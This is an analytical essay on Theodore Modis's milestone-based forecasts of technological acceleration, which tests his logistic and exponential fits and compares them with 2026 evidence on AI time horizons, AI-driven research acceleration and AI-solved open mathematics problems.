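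At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor that drove the same shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but changed little else. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. Machines no longer had to be crowded around a central shaft on several floors, so owners could build single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Many waited until their old buildings and equipment wore out before switching. Manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s, and David linked about half of the acceleration to the spread of electric motors.

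Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson applied the same idea to AI in a 2017 paper on the "modern productivity paradox". A company that adopts a new technology has to retrain its staff, reorganise their work and develop new products. Statisticians count the hours this takes but not most of what it creates, so measured productivity can fall at first and rise later.

They also tested whether one slow decade predicts another by comparing average US productivity growth in each ten-year period since the late 1940s with the average over the previous ten years. Growth in the earlier period explained almost none of the variation in the later one. Extrapolating the slow growth of the 1970s and 1980s would have missed the boom after 1995, and extrapolating the boom would have missed the slump after 2004. The test has little statistical power, since 70 years contain only seven separate decades.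 The result also applies to fast growth, so the faster growth since 2019 is no better a forecast than the slow growth before it.

Gordon replies that information technology already had its delayed boom, between 1996 and 2004, and that nothing guarantees another. The history of electricity can't settle this, because it shows only that a disappointing technology can still raise productivity later.

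Anyone who uses the delay to defend the years after 1995 should therefore predict when the gains will appear. If smartphones and gene editing take about 40 years, as electricity did, their largest effects on productivity should appear by around 2050.

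## How the arrival of AI changed the argument

In 2022 Modis counted five missing milestones. Three years later, in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, he accepted AI as a milestone on the level of the internet and dated it to 2023. That ended the gap at 28 years, ten years shorter than his logistic curve had predicted. Modis had taken the absence of milestones as confirmation of that curve, and he now took the arrival of AI as further support for it.

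### The new curve

The revised list of 14 milestones covers only human history. Modis left out the cosmic and biological milestones because their values are too small to affect the fit. He fitted his bell curve twice, once using dates averaged over all 128 events and once using only the 56 "major" ones, which appear at least twice in his data.

On the major dates, the last five intervals are 287, 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. None is longer than the one before it, and the latest is the shortest on the list, so the decline is still only a forecast. The curve predicts 27 years for the interval after AI and 35 for the one after that. If Modis is right, the first interval clearly longer than the one before it will end in about 2085.

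The table compares his forecasts with some simple alternatives, all counted from 2023.

| Basis for the forecast | Next milestone | The one after |
|---|---|---|
| Modis's 2002 exponential, resumed after AI | 2029 | 2033 |
| Exponential fitted to the revised list | 2040 | 2050 |
| New logistic, major events | 2050 | 2085 |
| New logistic, all events, as printed | 2052 | 2092 |
| New logistic, all events, from its printed constants | 2049 | 2082 |
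| Every interval 28 years, like the last | 2051 | 2079 |

The fourth and fifth rows should be identical, but the constants Modis published for the fit to all events give 2049, 2082 and 2135 for the next three milestones, while he printed 2052, 2092 and 2163. His constants for the major events do reproduce the dates he printed. The three-year difference hardly matters for the next milestone, but it means that his range of 2050 to 2052 is not a margin of error, and his previous forecast missed by ten years.

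The last row is more of a problem for him, because a world in which milestones keep arriving every 28 years looks the same as his declining one until about 2080.

Modis reports that the logistic fit to all events has an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be a perfect match. An exponential fitted by least squares to the same 13 values reaches 0.98 with two constants instead of three. R² is a poor test here because the few most recent values are so much larger than the others that they determine the result. For the oldest interval, which is 433,000 years in the list, the exponential gives about 9,000 years and the logistic about 155,000. So there is some evidence of a bend in the curve. From the Renaissance to the early twentieth century, each interval was less than half as long as the one before, and since then the intervals have shrunk by a smaller proportion.

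In his May 2026 restatement, Modis calls this a "slowing down of the time compression". But ordinary exponential growth has the same effect. Suppose the total number of milestones doubles every 50 years, starting from one. The next four milestones come at intervals of about 50, 29, 21 and 16 years. Each interval is shorter than the one before, first by 42 percent, then by 29 and then by 22. Slowing compression is therefore evidence against the steep exponential that Modis fitted in 2002, which shrinks every interval by the same proportion, but not against exponential growth in calendar time.

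The restatement is more cautious than the 2025 paper in places. Modis calls his method a heuristic and leaves open whether acceleration will continue, level off or reverse, though he also describes the curve's descent as inevitable. His other reason for expecting a peak is that world population grew fastest in about 1997, about 25 years before the top of his complexity curve. That is roughly how long a newborn takes to grow up and contribute new ideas. He does not offer this as proof. The match depends on dating AI to 2023, and the explanation assumes that new ideas come from people, which is a risky assumption for the decades after AI.

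### How the earlier forecasts scored

Whether the logistic or the exponential did better depends on which year is used for the AI milestone. Modis chose 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. Two earlier dates are also defensible. In 2012 a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and deep learning became the dominant approach in the field. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

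The table gives each forecast for the first milestone after 1995 and how far it was from the three dates. "Late" means AI came after the forecast date.

| Forecast | Date | AI in 2012 | AI in 2017 | AI in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modis's exponential | 2009 | 3 years late | 8 late | 14 late |
| Korotayev's hyperbola | 2012 | on time | 5 late | 11 late |
| Exponential, doubling every 50 years | 2031 | 19 early | 14 early | 8 early |
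| Modis's logistic | 2033 | 21 early | 16 early | 10 early |
| Same interval as the last, 45 years | 2040 | 28 early | 23 early | 17 early |

Only the two forecasts by Modis were published before 2012, so the other rows show what those patterns imply, not predictions made in advance. If AI's arrival is dated to 2023, his logistic forecast is four years closer than his exponential one, and the slow exponential is slightly closer than either. If it is dated to any time before 2021, the exponential he rejected is closer than the logistic he preferred.

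The exponential trend also required four more milestones by the end of 2021. If AI arrived in 2012, the next milestone was due about six years later, so two were missing by the end of 2021. If AI arrived in 2017, the next wasn't due until 2023 or 2024, so none were missing.

Even with Modis's own date, most of the evidence from the gap disappears. Korotayev's hyperbola implied an interval of 16.6 years after 1995, and the steady rate implied 47.5. AI arrived after 28 years, which is too long for the hyperbola and too short for the steady rate by about the same factor, 1.7. If intervals are fairly regular, the odds in favour of a steady rate therefore drop from about 25:1 to about even. If intervals are random and the rate depends on the latest milestone, the odds against Modis's exponential drop from 4:1 to 1.3:1.

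### When AI became a milestone

If AI counts as a milestone dating from 2012 or 2017, there was no gap when Modis announced one, because the latest milestone would have been nine or four years old at the end of 2021. Modis knew about AI but judged that it didn't count yet. In the 2022 paper that reported five missing milestones, he named AI as part of a cluster that might form the milestone due in 2033.

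In 2025 he wrote that people had recognised the importance of AI instantly. That is true of ChatGPT but not of deep learning, which he had left off his own list for a decade. Such a delay is to be expected if recognition usually lags behind invention.

If a milestone is dated by its impact on society, as Modis proposes, 2023 is a reasonable date for AI and may even be early. Few people in 1900 would have felt the impact of electricity that Modis describes. If AI has to change factories, homes and hospitals before it counts as a milestone, the date could move to 2030, which would appear to support his logistic curve strongly. But Modis did not apply this rule to the structure of DNA, and dating AI the way he dated that discovery gives 2012 or 2017.

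There is no neutral way to choose, and the choice reverses the result.

### Whether the curve can fail

Modis's logistic forecast for 2033 was wrong by ten years. The broader claim that growth is logistic is much harder to refute, because he can refit the curve after every surprise. His 2002 fit put the peak at the internet milestone, in the 1990s, and the new fit puts it between the internet and AI, at about 2015. The peak moved forward by about 20 years in the 23 years between the papers, and both times he concluded that the world was at the peak.

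A logistic curve is almost exponential until it nears its midpoint. A new fit can move that midpoint later if milestones start arriving faster, or earlier if they stop. Because a logistic can match an exponential run of milestones as closely as anyone likes, a good fit made in hindsight is no evidence for a ceiling.

Any forecaster should refit a curve to new data, but Modis has not named a result that would make him give up his. His own record suggests a test, which is whether the curve underestimates the pace twice in a row. The interval after the internet was 26 percent shorter than predicted. The interval after AI will also be at least 26 percent shorter than predicted if the next milestone comes before about 2043.

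### Measuring the pace of AI directly

People use milestones as a substitute for measuring how fast technology improves. Researchers can now measure some of AI's improvement directly, and most of their results from 2026 suggest that it is accelerating.

METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, meaning how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks now doubles about every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and reaches up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

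The doubling time for AI time horizons has shortened. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, wrote that horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. In January she forecast a horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, but by March, after a new model reached about 12 hours, she thought that forecast was far too low. A fall in the doubling time from more than six months to 3.6 months means that growth was faster than exponential. But a single change doesn't show that growth is hyperbolic, because the rate may have risen once and stayed there.

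Epoch AI, a research group, found a step up in the pace of AI progress on three of its four measures around the time reasoning models arrived. These models work through a problem at length before answering. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on.

Time horizons are also an uneven measure of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. A tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This could exaggerate earlier progress, but all the growth since March 2025 has been above 30 minutes.

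The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, while a systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's more skilled testers did the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

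### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Evidence about the feedback loop that Good described matters far more for an intelligence explosion than any gap between milestones.

METR examined the pace of AI progress inside Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It found that capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, as summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase, and METR observed no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration.

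Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of the removed material had several plausible interpretations. For an explosion, the first doubling of speed would still have to cause another, and each round would have to overcome the rising difficulty of finding improvements. Still, the historical argument never had evidence like a measured loop with a gain of about two.

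### Shortfalls in real work

Most of these gains are on tasks that a computer can check. Companies train models by rewarding correct answers, which works well in programming and mathematics but badly where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

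Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark trends with data that OpenAI and Google released about their internal AI use. The task lengths he extrapolated from benchmarks, at 80 percent reliability, were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times Google's. His numbers imply that the models reliably handle real research tasks of only about 10 minutes.

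A lower level does not by itself mean slower growth. If real work always lagged benchmarks by a factor of 33, it would be five doublings behind, or about 18 months at METR's current pace. Naam's more serious finding is that the ratio is growing. OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. Four months is a short period, and he had little data from Anthropic, but if the ratio keeps growing, the benchmarks overstate the acceleration as well as the level.

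The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave a broader reason for caution in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argued that AI is like electricity or the internet, a very important technology whose effects take decades because people, companies and institutions adopt it slowly. Better models do not remove the need to test products, reorganise work and satisfy regulators. Kapoor responded similarly to METR's November results. He welcomed the more creative evaluations and told *MIT Technology Review*, according to Newsroom America, that he was not surprised to see models fall short on open-ended tasks.

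On this view, AI can be a milestone without bringing the next one any closer. Productivity has responded only modestly to AI so far, which fits this view well. The argument is weaker in fields with few obstacles to adoption, such as mathematics and AI research. An AI laboratory, for example, can start using a better model the day it is ready.

### A count of solved problems

In October 2026 OpenAI published full or partial solutions to 372 of about 4,000 open mathematics problems that it had given to an unreleased model. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, settled the Riemann hypothesis, a question about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

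*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most mentioned, 32 were resolved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. Even at that record pace, the chance of 32 solutions in half a year would be far below one in a trillion trillion, so luck cannot explain the increase.

Progress on these 100 mathematical problems is much better evidence of acceleration than a list of milestones. People who compile milestones decide what was important after seeing how things turned out, whereas thousands of mathematicians had drawn attention to these problems before anyone solved them. The list has a fixed length, so it also records failures, and most of the 100 problems are still open. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, could be dated without waiting 20 years to see whether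 it changed society.

The method can be biased because a solution attracts new papers. The ranking must count only mentions from before the solution, or solved problems will rise up the list. Recorded solutions can also cluster when people belatedly notice older ones. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a list of problems posed by Paul Erdős, and Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, though some had been solved years earlier. Solutions to the 100 most famous problems in mathematics are unlikely to go unnoticed like this.

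Ranking problems by importance instead of fame shows the same wave. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) bases its ranking on language models' judgments of which of two problems matters more. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count 90 of those 500 among the problems in OpenAI's October release. They also note that only 21 percent of the 372 results are counterexamples, so the model was not just searching for exceptions.

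Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a list of open problems that an editorial board of mathematicians has sorted into tiers, because some results matter far more than others. Modis's assumption that breakthroughs are equally important would be hard to defend even in mathematics, where experts can at least agree on what was solved.

### Many milestones or one

Mathematicians reacted to the October release as if it were a revolution. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Xiaolei Wu found that the group theory section contained "almost all the major open problems in my field". Henry Wilton, another contributor, replied in effect that open problems have only the value mathematicians gave them, as a yardstick and a source of long-term goals. Solving them quickly may make them useless as a yardstick without giving people the understanding they wanted.

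None of this has yet changed society on the scale of the printing press. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expects some to follow once people understand the ideas. Mathematics can reach Modis's list of milestones. Euclidean geometry is part of the seventh, and zero and decimals are part of the eighth, because people built on them for centuries.

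By Modis's method, everything AI achieved in 2026 falls inside the 2023 milestone. The count since then is zero, as it would be if AI had stopped improving the day after ChatGPT came out. The same thing happened on a smaller scale with the collapse in the cost of DNA sequencing, which falls inside the 1995 milestone. Counting milestones cannot reveal acceleration within one of them, however extreme, which is a serious defect in a method for detecting acceleration.

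Modis's own list also contains a precedent for counting AI's later products as separate milestones. The internet runs on transistors, but he gave it a new milestone instead of including it in the one for 1950, because it changed daily life in a new way. If AI leads to new kinds of medicine or materials that do the same, they should count separately too, even if AI did most of the inventing. His forecast for 2050 is a cluster of bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing. AI might speed up research in these fields, but laboratory work, clinical trials and manufacturing might hold it back. If that cluster arrives in the 2030s, Modis's curve will have underestimated the pace for the second time in a row. We would learn less from a 2030s without a milestone, because his logistic curve, a steady rate and the exponential fitted to his revised list all put the next one in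 2040 or later.
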